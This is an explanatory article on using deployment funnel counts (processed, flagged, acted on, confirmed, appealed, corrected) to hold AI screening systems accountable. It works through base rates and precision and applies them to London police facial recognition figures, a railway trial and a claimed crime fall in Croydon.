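# Deployment funnel statistics as an accountability tool for AI systems

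## What a deployment funnel is and why an accuracy score cannot replace it

Many organisations use AI systems to pick a few cases out of a very large number. Police forces compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, hospitals screen patients for early signs of sepsis, welfare agencies look for fraudulent claims, and video platforms look for uploads that break their rules. The software processes every case and flags some. People, or further software, then act on some of the flags, and later evidence shows which flags were right. A deployment funnel is the sequence of counts at each stage, from all the cases the system processed to the outcomes that someone later confirmed or reversed. Deployment funnel statistics are the published counts. London's police publish some of these counts for live facial recognition, and European law requires online platforms to publish others.

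A full funnel has seven stages.

| Stage | What the operator counts |
|---|---|
| Processed | Every case the system scanned in the period |
| Flagged | Cases the system singled out for attention |
| Reviewed | Flags that a person examined before anything else happened |
| Acted on | Flags that led to a stop, a removal, a suspended payment, a treatment |
| Confirmed | Flags that later, independent evidence showed to be right or wrong |
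| Appealed | Actions that the affected person contested |
| Corrected | Actions that the operator, a court or another body reversed or made good |

Real funnels can differ from this sequence. Some platforms remove posts with no human review, so the third stage is empty. Sometimes only an appeal produces evidence about whether a flag was right, so confirmation comes after the appeal. If the system fails to flag a case it should have flagged, that case does not appear after the first stage.

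The early counts are also much easier to collect than the late ones. A computer log records how many flags the software raised, but not which ones were mistakes. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute makes this the centre of his criticism of European reporting rules. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, he separates operational metrics, which are plain counts of posts, blocks or appeals, from evaluation metrics, which need a human judgement about whether each decision was correct under the platform's own rules. If removals double from one quarter to the next, the count alone cannot show whether users posted more forbidden material, the software got better at finding it, or the software began to remove innocent posts. A funnel therefore needs confirmed outcomes to measure performance, because one that stops at "acted on" records only activity.

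### Four kinds of result

If someone knows the truth about every case, each case falls into one of four cells, according to whether the condition was present and whether the system flagged the case. Statisticians call this two-by-two table a confusion matrix. The one below describes an invented system that scans 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 have the condition. The system flags 90% of those 100 cases and 0.1% of the others.

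| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 right flags | 1,000 wrong flags | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 missed cases | 998,900 rightly left alone | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in their denominators, the totals that they divide by.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classified correctly: (90 + 998,900) ÷ 1,000,000, or 99.9%.
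- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%. Doctors call it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the system flagged: 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system wrongly flagged: 1,000 ÷ 999,900, or 0.1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, here 99.9%.

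So an operator could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate even though eleven of every twelve people it flags have done nothing wrong. A system that never flagged anybody would find no one, yet it would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would classify 999,900 cases correctly. Accuracy is misleading here because the bottom right-hand cell holds nearly a million easy cases, which any system would get right by doing nothing. These far outnumber the 1,100 cases in which the system flagged someone or should have.

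The false positive rate is misleading in a subtler way. "The system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand" and "92% of flags are wrong" both correctly describe the same 1,000 people. The first divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number of innocent people, while the second divides it by the number of people flagged. A passer-by wondering about the chance of a mistaken stop wants the first figure, but an officer looking at an alert, or a judge asked to rely on one, wants the second.

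### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Precision depends on how common the condition is among the cases processed, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the dependence exactly:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all cases that are both true and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged, whether true or not. In the example, the base rate is 100 in a million, or 0.0001, so the top line is 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. The bottom line adds 0.001 × 0.9999, or about 0.001, to this. Dividing the two gives a precision of 0.083, or 8.3%. If the condition were a hundred times as common, there would be 10,000 true cases in the million. The same system would then raise 9,000 right flags and 990 wrong ones, and its precision would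 be 90%.

In surveillance, the base rate often falls because operators scan more people for the same targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the expected number of flags as rs + nq, where r is the number of real targets, s the recall, n the number of innocent people and q the false positive rate. Scanning more innocent people increases only nq. If our system scanned two million people for the same 100 targets, it would raise about 2,000 false flags and 90 correct ones, and precision would drop to about 4%.

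Writing the rule in terms of odds shows how good a system would have to be. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely the system is to flag a true case than a false one. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random case is true multiplied by this ratio. The invented system has a very high likelihood ratio, 900, but most of its flags are still wrong because the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. For half of its flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 9,999.

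In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies this arithmetic to the risk tools that American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of 9 when the base rate is 10%, 19 at 5%, about 32 at 3% and 99 at 1%. In most jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent felony during the pretrial period, and Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. With those ratios and a 3% base rate, between 6% and 16% of "high risk" flags are right. Pollanen also takes the reciprocal of precision to get a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court must hold to prevent one violent offence, which is between about 6 and 17 on the same figures.

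A system with low precision can still be worth using. The system in the table narrows a million cases to 1,090 and keeps 90 of the 100 that matter, so a flagged case is about 800 times as likely to be true as a random one. That is an excellent result if a flag leads a nurse to take a second look at a chart, but it is hard to defend if a flag sends someone to jail. Pollanen uses 50% as a yardstick by analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", but says that the law of pretrial detention sets no such number. How much precision is enough depends on the action that follows the flag, and no formula can determine it.

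None of the mathematics is new. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy, to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. It credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that summaries of a classifier based on precision change with the base rate, while those based on the ROC curve do not. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, AUC, is among the most common scores in published evaluations. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is convenient for comparing two models, but it also cannot show how often a tool's flags are correct. As Pollanen points out, it measures how well the tool ranks people.

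### What a sound benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Even a flawless benchmark, with no mislabelled cases, no test material leaked into training and no other faults, lacks several things that determine what the system does in use.

One is the live base rate. Test designers often include many true cases, because a set with only one in ten thousand would have to be huge to measure recall. On 10,000 test cases, half of them true, the invented system raises 4,500 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, which gives it 99.9% precision and 95% accuracy. After deployment, where one case in ten thousand is true, its accuracy rises to 99.9% but its precision falls to 8%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system works better in deployment than in testing.

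Combining a benchmark's recall and false positive rate with the local base rate in Bayes' rule gives a useful first estimate, but it assumes that the two rates will be the same in the field as in the test. Medical experience contradicts that assumption. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, treats it as well established that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. There is no more reason to expect constant rates from a face recognition system that encounters poor light and turned heads. The rates in deployment can only be learned by counting cases there.

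A benchmark score also does not show which threshold the operator will choose. Most systems give each case a score and flag it if the score is above the threshold. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* analyses a simple model in which a system flags anyone who matches at least a certain number of suspicious attributes. Raising that number removes wrong flags very quickly at first. Beyond a point it also removes real targets, so precision may level off, and at the extreme the system flags hardly anyone. Two operators using the same AI model can therefore produce very different funnels. Yet *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, lists threshold selection among the details that reports on diagnostic AI frequently omit. Adjusting the scores afterwards does not remove the need to choose a threshold. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves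 the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged, because the threshold still divides people into the same two groups.

Outcomes also depend on what staff do with the flags. Suppose that reviewers look at all 1,090 flags in the example and dismiss 800 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 of the right ones. The organisation then acts against 280 people, of whom 80 are true cases. The precision of its actions is 29%, well above the software's 8%, while recall for the whole process falls from 90% to 80%. If the reviewers instead approve every flag, 1,090 people face action and the review only adds delay. The software and its benchmark score are the same in both cases. Staff may also ignore a tool. Pollanen cites a study by Stevenson which found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, had minimal effect on detention rates after its introduction. Pollanen suggests that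 judges may have sensed that the flags were not very informative. That is a guess, and habit would explain the result equally well, but either way the tool's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence.

Last, a benchmark does not record what happens to the person flagged. An accuracy score counts a needless second look at a file and a wrongful arrest as one error each. It also does not show how long a mistake lasted or whether anyone corrected it. Only the action, appeal and correction stages of the funnel record those facts.

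Unlike a deployment funnel, a benchmark can measure how many true cases a system misses, because its designers know every answer. An operator who investigates only flagged cases never learns that number. A benchmark is also the only evidence available before a system is deployed.

### What the counts could do for accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) reports the view that it goes back to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today citizens expect the authorities to give the account instead. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought the term had come to cover every good intention and proposed a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct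 to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict can lead to a penalty or a reward. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can prompt a parliament that does.

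Stage counts help with every part of this relationship, but most with the information that the actor owes. A forum that receives only "99.9% accurate" can only accept or reject the figure, while one that receives the counts can calculate precision itself and see which denominator the operator chose. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Counts are better for establishing facts than for assigning causality or responsibility. They can show that 200 people lost a payment because of wrong flags, but not whether the vendor, the manager who set the threshold or the reviewer was at fault.

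A committee can use funnel statistics to decide what to ask. If reviewers upheld 99% of flags and appeal bodies later reversed a third of the resulting actions, the committee can ask the people who run the review why reviewers upheld the flags behind those reversals. If 1,090 flags went in and the reports mention only 900 decisions, it can ask what happened to the other 190.

The forum also needs a standard to reach a judgement, such as a maximum number of wrong stops for each right one, preferably set before the figures arrive. It needs power to impose consequences. A rule could require an operator to suspend a system whose precision falls below a stated floor, and the count would then trigger the suspension, but somebody has to write and enforce the rule.

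Bovens maintains that transparency alone is not accountability, because information can be published without any particular forum scrutinizing it. He also requires that the actor be obliged to come forward, "instead of being at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". By that test, a company that posts a few flattering counts on its website, and is free to stop next year, is partly transparent but not accountable.

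### Forerunners in criminal justice and medicine

The idea of publishing what happens to cases at each stage is older than its use for AI. In 1967 a commission appointed by President Lyndon Johnson published *The Challenge of Crime in a Free Society*, a report on American law enforcement. Alfred Blumstein, the commission's director of technology, and his group drew the report's flowchart of how cases moved from the police through the courts to prison, probation or release. Blumstein later told the radio station WUTC (2017) that one result was "a movement toward thinking of the criminal justice system as a system". According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, nobody had examined police, prosecution, defence, courts and corrections in a single frame before. A later version of the chart is still in circulation as VictimLaw's *Criminal Justice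 System Flowchart*.

The lines on the 1967 chart were thicker where there were more cases, but the thickness was only suggestive because no nationwide figures existed. The commission's staff did estimate numbers for the most serious classes of crime. Some 2.78 million reported offences in 1965 led to about 727,000 arrests, and the numbers fell further at each later step. The stages used different units, a problem that anyone compiling a deployment funnel will recognise. The police counted arrests, the courts counted cases and the prisons counted offenders, so the staff could not simply divide the count at one stage by the count at the one before.

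Medicine went further and made the diagram a condition of good reporting. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for randomised trials that first appeared in 1996. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), requires authors to report how many participants they randomly assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment and how many entered the main analysis, along with losses and the reasons for them. The companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, explains that losses matter because the participants who drop out are unlikely to resemble those who remain. A patient may miss the final examination because the illness flared up or because the treatment did harm, and a trial that omits such patients will make the treatment look better than it is. The same reasoning applies to flags that nobody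 reviewed and appeals that nobody decided.

STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a similar standard for diagnostic tests and is closer to the case of an AI system that raises flags. Under the 2015 edition by Bossuyt and colleagues, every report should include a flow diagram and a full cross-tabulation of test results against the best available evidence of disease. It should also give the threshold, explain why the researchers chose it, and state whether they fixed it in advance.

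The order in which such a diagram branches determines which rates a reader can take from it. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives an example in which researchers first divided patients by disease. Of 90 patients with the condition, 68 tested positive, a sensitivity of 76%, and of 51 without it, 46 tested negative, a specificity of 90%. Had the diagram divided them first by test result, it would have shown 73 positives, 68 of them correct, a precision of 93%. That precision would not have applied outside the study, because the researchers recruited people with and without the condition separately and so set the base rate themselves. If 1% of patients had the condition, only about 7% of the test's positives would be correct. A deployment funnel always branches by flag first, so readers can readily calculate precision at the actual base rate in deployment. They can estimate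 recall only if someone also checks a sample of the cases that the system did not flag.

These rules have been widely adopted, but it is less clear whether they changed what researchers publish. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had fuller reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items, though they add that nobody can prove the endorsement was the cause. For STARD, Bossuyt and colleagues report an average gain of 1.4 items after the first edition, a 25-item checklist, came out in 2003. Studies of medical AI still fall short. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, found that many tests were reported with too few figures for the reviewers to reconstruct the two-by-two table. These gaps remained even though journal editors can send a manuscript back until the numbers are added. A police force or a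 platform that publishes its own counts has no such check unless a legislature or a regulator provides one.

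## Listing the stages and choosing denominators: live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score is above the threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used the technology in everyday policing since 2020, mostly from vans parked in busy streets for a few hours at a time. It publishes counts for every deployment and issued its first annual report in October 2025. The counts are detailed enough to fill in most of a funnel. The police and their critics have argued since 2018 about what to divide them by.

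### Writing out the funnel

The annual report covers the year from 11 September 2024 to 10 September 2025. Its main counts fit the seven stages as follows.

| Stage | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | 3,147,436 | Faces |
| Flagged | 2,077 | Alerts |
| Reviewed | – | Alerts that an officer checked |
| Acted on | 962 arrests; no total for stops | Arrests, people |
| Confirmed | 10 judged false | Alerts |
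| Appealed | – | Complaints and legal claims |
| Corrected | – | Apologies, compensation, changes to the watchlist |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the press release that accompanied the report, gives figures for faces (more than three million), false alerts (ten) and arrests (962). Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives the number of alerts and says they came from 203 deployments. The dashes mark stages for which neither source gives a figure.

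According to Jacques, the courts wanted 549 of the people arrested, the Met wanted 347, and 85 had breached conditions such as those imposed on sex offenders. These figures add up to 981, which is 19 more than the 962 arrests, perhaps because some people belonged in two categories. The gap is small, but adding up the parts is quick and should be the first check on any published funnel.

The Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), allows more checks of this kind. It has one row for each deployment, with the watchlist size, the threshold, the alerts, their outcomes and an estimate of the faces seen. The 295 rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,496 arrests. Several rows contain errors. For Bromley on 29 September, the log shows seven alerts and four arrests, but no true or false alerts.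 For Catford on 10 September, it shows 13 alerts in total, but 13 true alerts and one false one. For Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as a rate of 0.00008%. The correct figure is 0.008%, and somebody seems to have added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100. These errors barely affect the annual totals, but they could badly mislead anyone comparing locations.

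### What each change of unit hides

The counts start with faces and end with criminal charges, and the unit changes at almost every stage.

Each face counted is one pass in front of a camera. Someone who walks to the station in the morning and back in the evening may count twice, so three million faces represent fewer than three million Londoners. The College of Policing is the professional body for police in England and Wales. Its *Terminology* officially defines the false alert rate as a proportion of the people who pass through the camera's zone, but the forces record faces in their logs. A rate per face is also an average over everybody, but a person who closely resembles a photograph on the watchlist has a much higher risk of a false alert than others, and faces that risk again at each deployment.

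The next unit is the alert, a match between a face and a picture. One person can set off two alerts, and officers can lose a person in the crowd before reaching them. The College of Policing counts a false alert as confirmed only after officers have engaged with the person and found that they are not the person in the picture, which is impossible when officers stop nobody. The Met's log therefore has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. In 2026 it lists roughly 50 alerts as "true" but unconfirmed and none as false but unconfirmed. If all 50 were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to about 2.3%. The Met's claim of few false alerts therefore holds even under this extreme assumption. The same claim might not hold for an operator with more unconfirmed alerts.

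Anyone worried about wrongful stops most needs to know how many people were stopped, but the log has no column for this. Its last outcome column, "No action", could mean that officers spoke to someone and let them go or that they never approached. The rows do not show which meaning is correct, and they seem to treat unconfirmed alerts inconsistently. At Tottenham Court Road on 27 February there were 13 alerts, two of them unconfirmed, and the outcomes add up to 11, so the unconfirmed alerts seem to have been left out. In Croydon the next day there were 23 alerts, again with two unconfirmed, but the outcomes add up to 23.

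*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a record of a small government trial at the port of Holyhead, avoids this confusion by using separate columns for correct alerts and "positive interventions", with a matching pair for incorrect ones. On the evening of 27 November, one alert among 450 faces was correct and led to an intervention but no arrest. The same entry in the Met's log would not show whether anybody had stopped the traveller.

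The arrest is a clearer unit, though the force speaks of 962 arrests and Jacques of 962 people, and police can arrest the same person twice in a year. The step from arrest to charge is harder to follow because the Met gives only running totals for charges. By October 2025, more than 1,400 arrests since the technology's use expanded had led to charges or cautions for more than 1,000 people. Those totals cover a longer period than the annual report, so dividing them by its 962 arrests would not give a valid charge rate. The running totals can still show a trend. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* reports 773 people charged or cautioned out of just over 1,000 arrests as of mid-2025. By spring 2026 the figures were 1,400 out of 2,100, so the share had fallen from roughly three quarters to two thirds.

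That fall could have happened without the arrests becoming less justified, because when arrests rise quickly, a larger share of them are recent and prosecutors have not yet decided those cases. A charge is also a poor test of many of the arrests. More than half of those in the annual report were of people wanted by the courts, who may have been charged years earlier and then failed to appear. To track properly whether arrests lead to charges, the Met would have to take everyone arrested in one period and report what had happened to each of them after a fixed time, such as twelve months.

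### Several rates from one set of counts

The same few counts yield at least five rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 | How likely is one pass in front of the camera to cause a false alert? |
| False alerts per alert | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.48% | How often does an alert point to the wrong person? |
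| Arrests per alert | 962 ÷ 2,077 | 46% | How often does an alert end in an arrest? |
| Arrests per face | 962 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,272 | How many faces do the police scan for each arrest? |
| Arrests per deployment | 962 ÷ 203 | 4.7 | What does a session with a van and a team of officers produce? |

The number of false alerts per face scanned is very nearly the false positive rate, because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. The share of alerts that are false is one minus the precision, and the precision is 99.5% if every alert not judged false was correct. Someone deciding whether the scanning is proportionate would look at arrests per face scanned, and a police finance director would look at arrests per deployment.

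The table does not include recall because a wanted person whom the system fails to match is counted as just another face. The College of Policing notes that a force can measure recall only by "seeding", which means putting police staff on a special watchlist, sending them past the camera and counting how often an alert follows.

### The dispute over denominators

Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, began the dispute in 2018 by dividing the Met's false alerts by all its alerts. In the early trials, 102 of 104 alerts (98%) had been wrong. The Met divided the false alerts by the number of faces scanned and got a tiny fraction of 1%.

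A year later Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of the Met's trials, and its results showed that even "per alert" can mean several things. The software raised 42 alerts at the deployments they examined, and officers rejected 16 of them on screen. Officers decided to approach the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Eight of those stopped were the right person and 14 were the wrong one. The system was right in 19% of all alerts, 31% of those that officers accepted and 36% of those that ended in a stop. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, worked through these figures and pointed out that even the most favourable rate was below half.

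StatsChat also had the best reply to the police's choice of denominator. If errors are counted per face scanned, leaving the software switched off gives a lower error rate than the one in a thousand the police quoted, and measuring accuracy has the same flaw. The blog added that news stories about the dispute did not really address what the error rate should be, which would depend on the harm of a false match and the benefit of a true one.

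Big Brother Watch (2023) restated the case using a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one, an error rate of 0.08% per face and 87.5% per alert. At that time the Met was quoting a false alert rate of one in 6,000 faces, and the group objected that this figure doesn't reflect how many alerts are true. Both sides' figures are correct and the objection is valid, but a rate per alert doesn't reflect how many people the cameras scan, so it can't be used to measure the risk to the public at large.

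According to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, false alerts outnumbered true ones across British forces in every year from 2017 to 2020, and the reverse has been true in every year since 2022. For London, South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the share of false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure needs caution because it apparently rests on only eight alerts. It exactly matches the Oxford Circus result, and the Met deployed the cameras only three times that year. The direction of the change is not in doubt, however, since the 2025 figure rests on about two thousand alerts.

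Part of the improvement probably comes from a higher threshold. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software and predicted about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6. At that rate, the three million faces in the annual report would have produced about 525 false alerts, but the Met counted ten. The Met now generally uses 0.64. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people, and the street counts don't include those misses. The watchlist has grown too, from about 16,800 names in January 2026 to about 18,500 in October. With a longer list, more passers-by are on it, so there are more true alerts and a smaller share of all alerts are false.

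Critics once preferred to cite the share of alerts that were false, but that share is now below 1% and favours the police. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because none of its 61 alerts in three months was false. That figure measures precision and leaves out anyone the cameras missed. The sample is also small. A system with 5% of its alerts wrong would still have about a one in 23 chance of producing 61 correct alerts in a row. Critics now focus on the next stage of the funnel. Big Brother Watch (2025) responded to the Met's annual report by saying that most of the people flagged "were not wanted for arrest". The counts support the slightly weaker claim that 54% of alerts did not end in an arrest.

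### A trial with no correct alerts

On 11 February 2026 the British Transport Police, who police the railways, began what they describe as a six-month pilot of their own at London Bridge station. Its purpose, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*, was to find people wanted for serious criminal offences. The software came from NEC, the Japanese company that also supplies the Met. The force planned to keep a record of deployment results, which British Transport Police's *LFR Policy* (2026) lists among its supplementary documents.

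Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported in June that cameras at London stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that by the end of September the total had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, at a cost of £320,000.

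On the June figures, the false alert rate per face was one in 330,000, or 0.0003%, the same as in the Met's annual report, but the precision was zero. The Met's pilot in Croydon, south London, which used cameras fixed to lampposts, provides an even closer comparison. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the counts.

| Deployments | Faces | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
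|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 315,000 | 962 |
| Croydon lamppost pilot | more than 470,000 | 1 | 470,000 | 173 |
| Railway stations, to September 2026 | more than 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0 |

The stations have the lowest false alert rate in the table, but the deployments there produced no useful results. A false alert rate per face scanned would be at least as low if the watchlist were empty.

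The most likely explanation is the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. The Met's cameras produced about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. At that rate, the 330,000 faces scanned by the railway cameras by June would have yielded more than 200 correct alerts. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has happened zero times in n attempts, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 110,000. Correct alerts were therefore probably at least 70 times rarer at the stations than on the Met's streets. The railway police were searching for people wanted for serious offences, while the Met's list also includes people who missed a court date or must obey court conditions. The Met also chooses high-crime areas. Both differences would make the base rate lower at the stations.

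Figures from another force fit this explanation, though they are few. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses much the same columns as the Met's log. On two dates in late 2025 when the city-centre watchlist held just under 3,000 names, the cameras raised seven alerts from about 33,000 faces, or one per 4,700 faces. On three December dates with around 9,000 names, they raised 40 alerts from about 97,000 faces, or one per 2,400. Different crowds before Christmas could account for some of the increase.

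Low recall could also produce a run of zero correct alerts, if the cameras were badly placed or the threshold was too high. The counts alone cannot rule this out, but a seeded test could, at little cost. If the system recognised most of the staff who walked past, the force could conclude that the wanted people had not been there. The zero precision figure is also weak evidence about the software, because it rests on a single alert. The trial did provide a good measure of the yield from scanning those stations with that watchlist, which was no correct alerts for £320,000.

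### After a correct alert

Most of what the police do with the technology follows alerts that are correct, but only in the sense that the face matched the photograph. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the system, examines what happens after an alert. She counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests, or about four such people for every five arrests.

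If Garbett took the 925 from the "No action" column of the Met's log, the figure may be too high, because that column does not show whether officers stopped the person. But she has no better figure to check it against. She asked whether people could have a record of being stopped, to explain to an employer why they were late. The mayor replied that the police need not make one when they stop and speak to someone, whether or not facial recognition was the reason. Such stops are the most common way for an alert to affect someone without an arrest. Alerts with no action have continued, with 1,051 in the 2026 log to mid-October.

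A stop without an arrest is not necessarily a mistake. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were on the watchlist so that police could check on them, and they were complying. Some people will regard those 27 stops as useful supervision, others as harassment of people who were obeying the rules. Counting them as successes because the face matched, or as failures because nobody was arrested, builds one of those judgments into the statistics. A separate line for "stopped to check conditions, none breached" would let readers decide. The share of alerts that end in arrest also depends heavily on whom a force puts on its watchlist and why. In Manchester on 12 December 2025, for example, 15 alerts led to one arrest and 12 "other" outcomes.

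A correct match does not by itself give an officer the reasonable suspicion needed to detain someone for questioning, according to a study in the journal *Data & Policy* cited by South West Londoner. A match alone therefore does not oblige the person approached to cooperate. No column records whether people know this or how many keep walking, and the law makes that omission more important.

In February 2024, a false alert outside London Bridge station led police to stop Shaun Thompson, who was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to protect young people from knife crime. The system had misidentified him as a wanted man. Garbett writes that officers held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport. According to South West Londoner, they had demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. Thompson told the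 BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive" (*No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*).

In a funnel, Thompson's stop counts as one false alert and no arrest, which is consistent with the Met's statement that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. A measure of duration would have captured what the funnel leaves out, and the annual report includes one. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Thompson's stop, seven months before the reporting year began, lasted at least six times as long as any of those.

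Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026 and ruled for the force in April. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court found the policy compatible with human rights law, with clear, precise and effective safeguards. In the same statement, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the technology saves officers' time and money. He said the force had made more than 2,100 arrests using the technology since the start of 2024, 24% of them for offences involving violence against women and girls, and that more than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. He also said more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts.

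For a victim whose attacker had been free for years, one arrest may matter more than any rate. But police would have found some of these people anyway, at home or during another stop. Only the remaining arrests are a gain from the cameras, and the total doesn't show how many there are. Checking the claim about time and money requires a count of officer hours, which the Met has declined to give. Garbett asked how many officers a deployment takes and what it costs, and learned that the force does not collate the costs because the cameras support wider operations. She also found in the annual report that the most common offences behind the arrests were types of theft. This is compatible with the force's figure for violence against women and girls, which combines several offences that the report ranks individually, but a reader who sees only one of the two gets a very different picture of what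 the cameras are for.

### Testing the claim that crime fell in Croydon

In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police made a larger claim, that the technology had reduced crime. The Croydon pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras at each end of the high street. The Met reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and that offences involving violence against women and girls fell 21%. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, presented this as evidence of how powerful the tool is. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) more cautiously says that the pilot "coincided with" the fall.

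Comparing the same months removes the effect of the seasons, but little else. The press release gives no figure for a similar town centre without the cameras. If crime fell by 10% there too, the pilot had almost no effect, and if it rose by 5%, the pilot looks better than the Met claimed. The force chose Croydon because it was a hotspot, and places chosen for unusually high crime tend to move back towards their average with or without an intervention.

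Police were also using facial recognition in Croydon the year before. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, issued in January 2026, counts 249 arrests from the technology there since the start of 2024, more than half of them from before the lamppost cameras were installed. So the 10.5% figure at best compares fixed cameras with van-mounted ones, rather than facial recognition with no facial recognition.

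At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests amount to about 100 hours of operation, spread over 24 sessions. Six months contain nearly 4,400 hours, so the cameras were on for little more than 2% of the time. They could still have reduced crime by taking active offenders off the street or by deterring others who did not know when the cameras were running. The first is plausible, since 61% of the offences behind the arrests had been committed in Croydon. Testing for either effect would require data on reoffending and on the timing of crimes, and a way to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the extra officers on the street during each session.

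A sound test would start with several town centres that had similar crime trends in recent years. The Met would introduce the cameras in some of them, ideally chosen at random, and keep ordinary patrols at equal strength in the rest. It would fix the boundaries, the offences to be counted and the length of the trial before starting. It would then compare the change in crime in the two groups, using numbers of offences as well as percentages, and check the surrounding streets in case offenders had moved there. The result would be uncertain with only a few areas, but it would be evidence about whether the cameras reduce crime.

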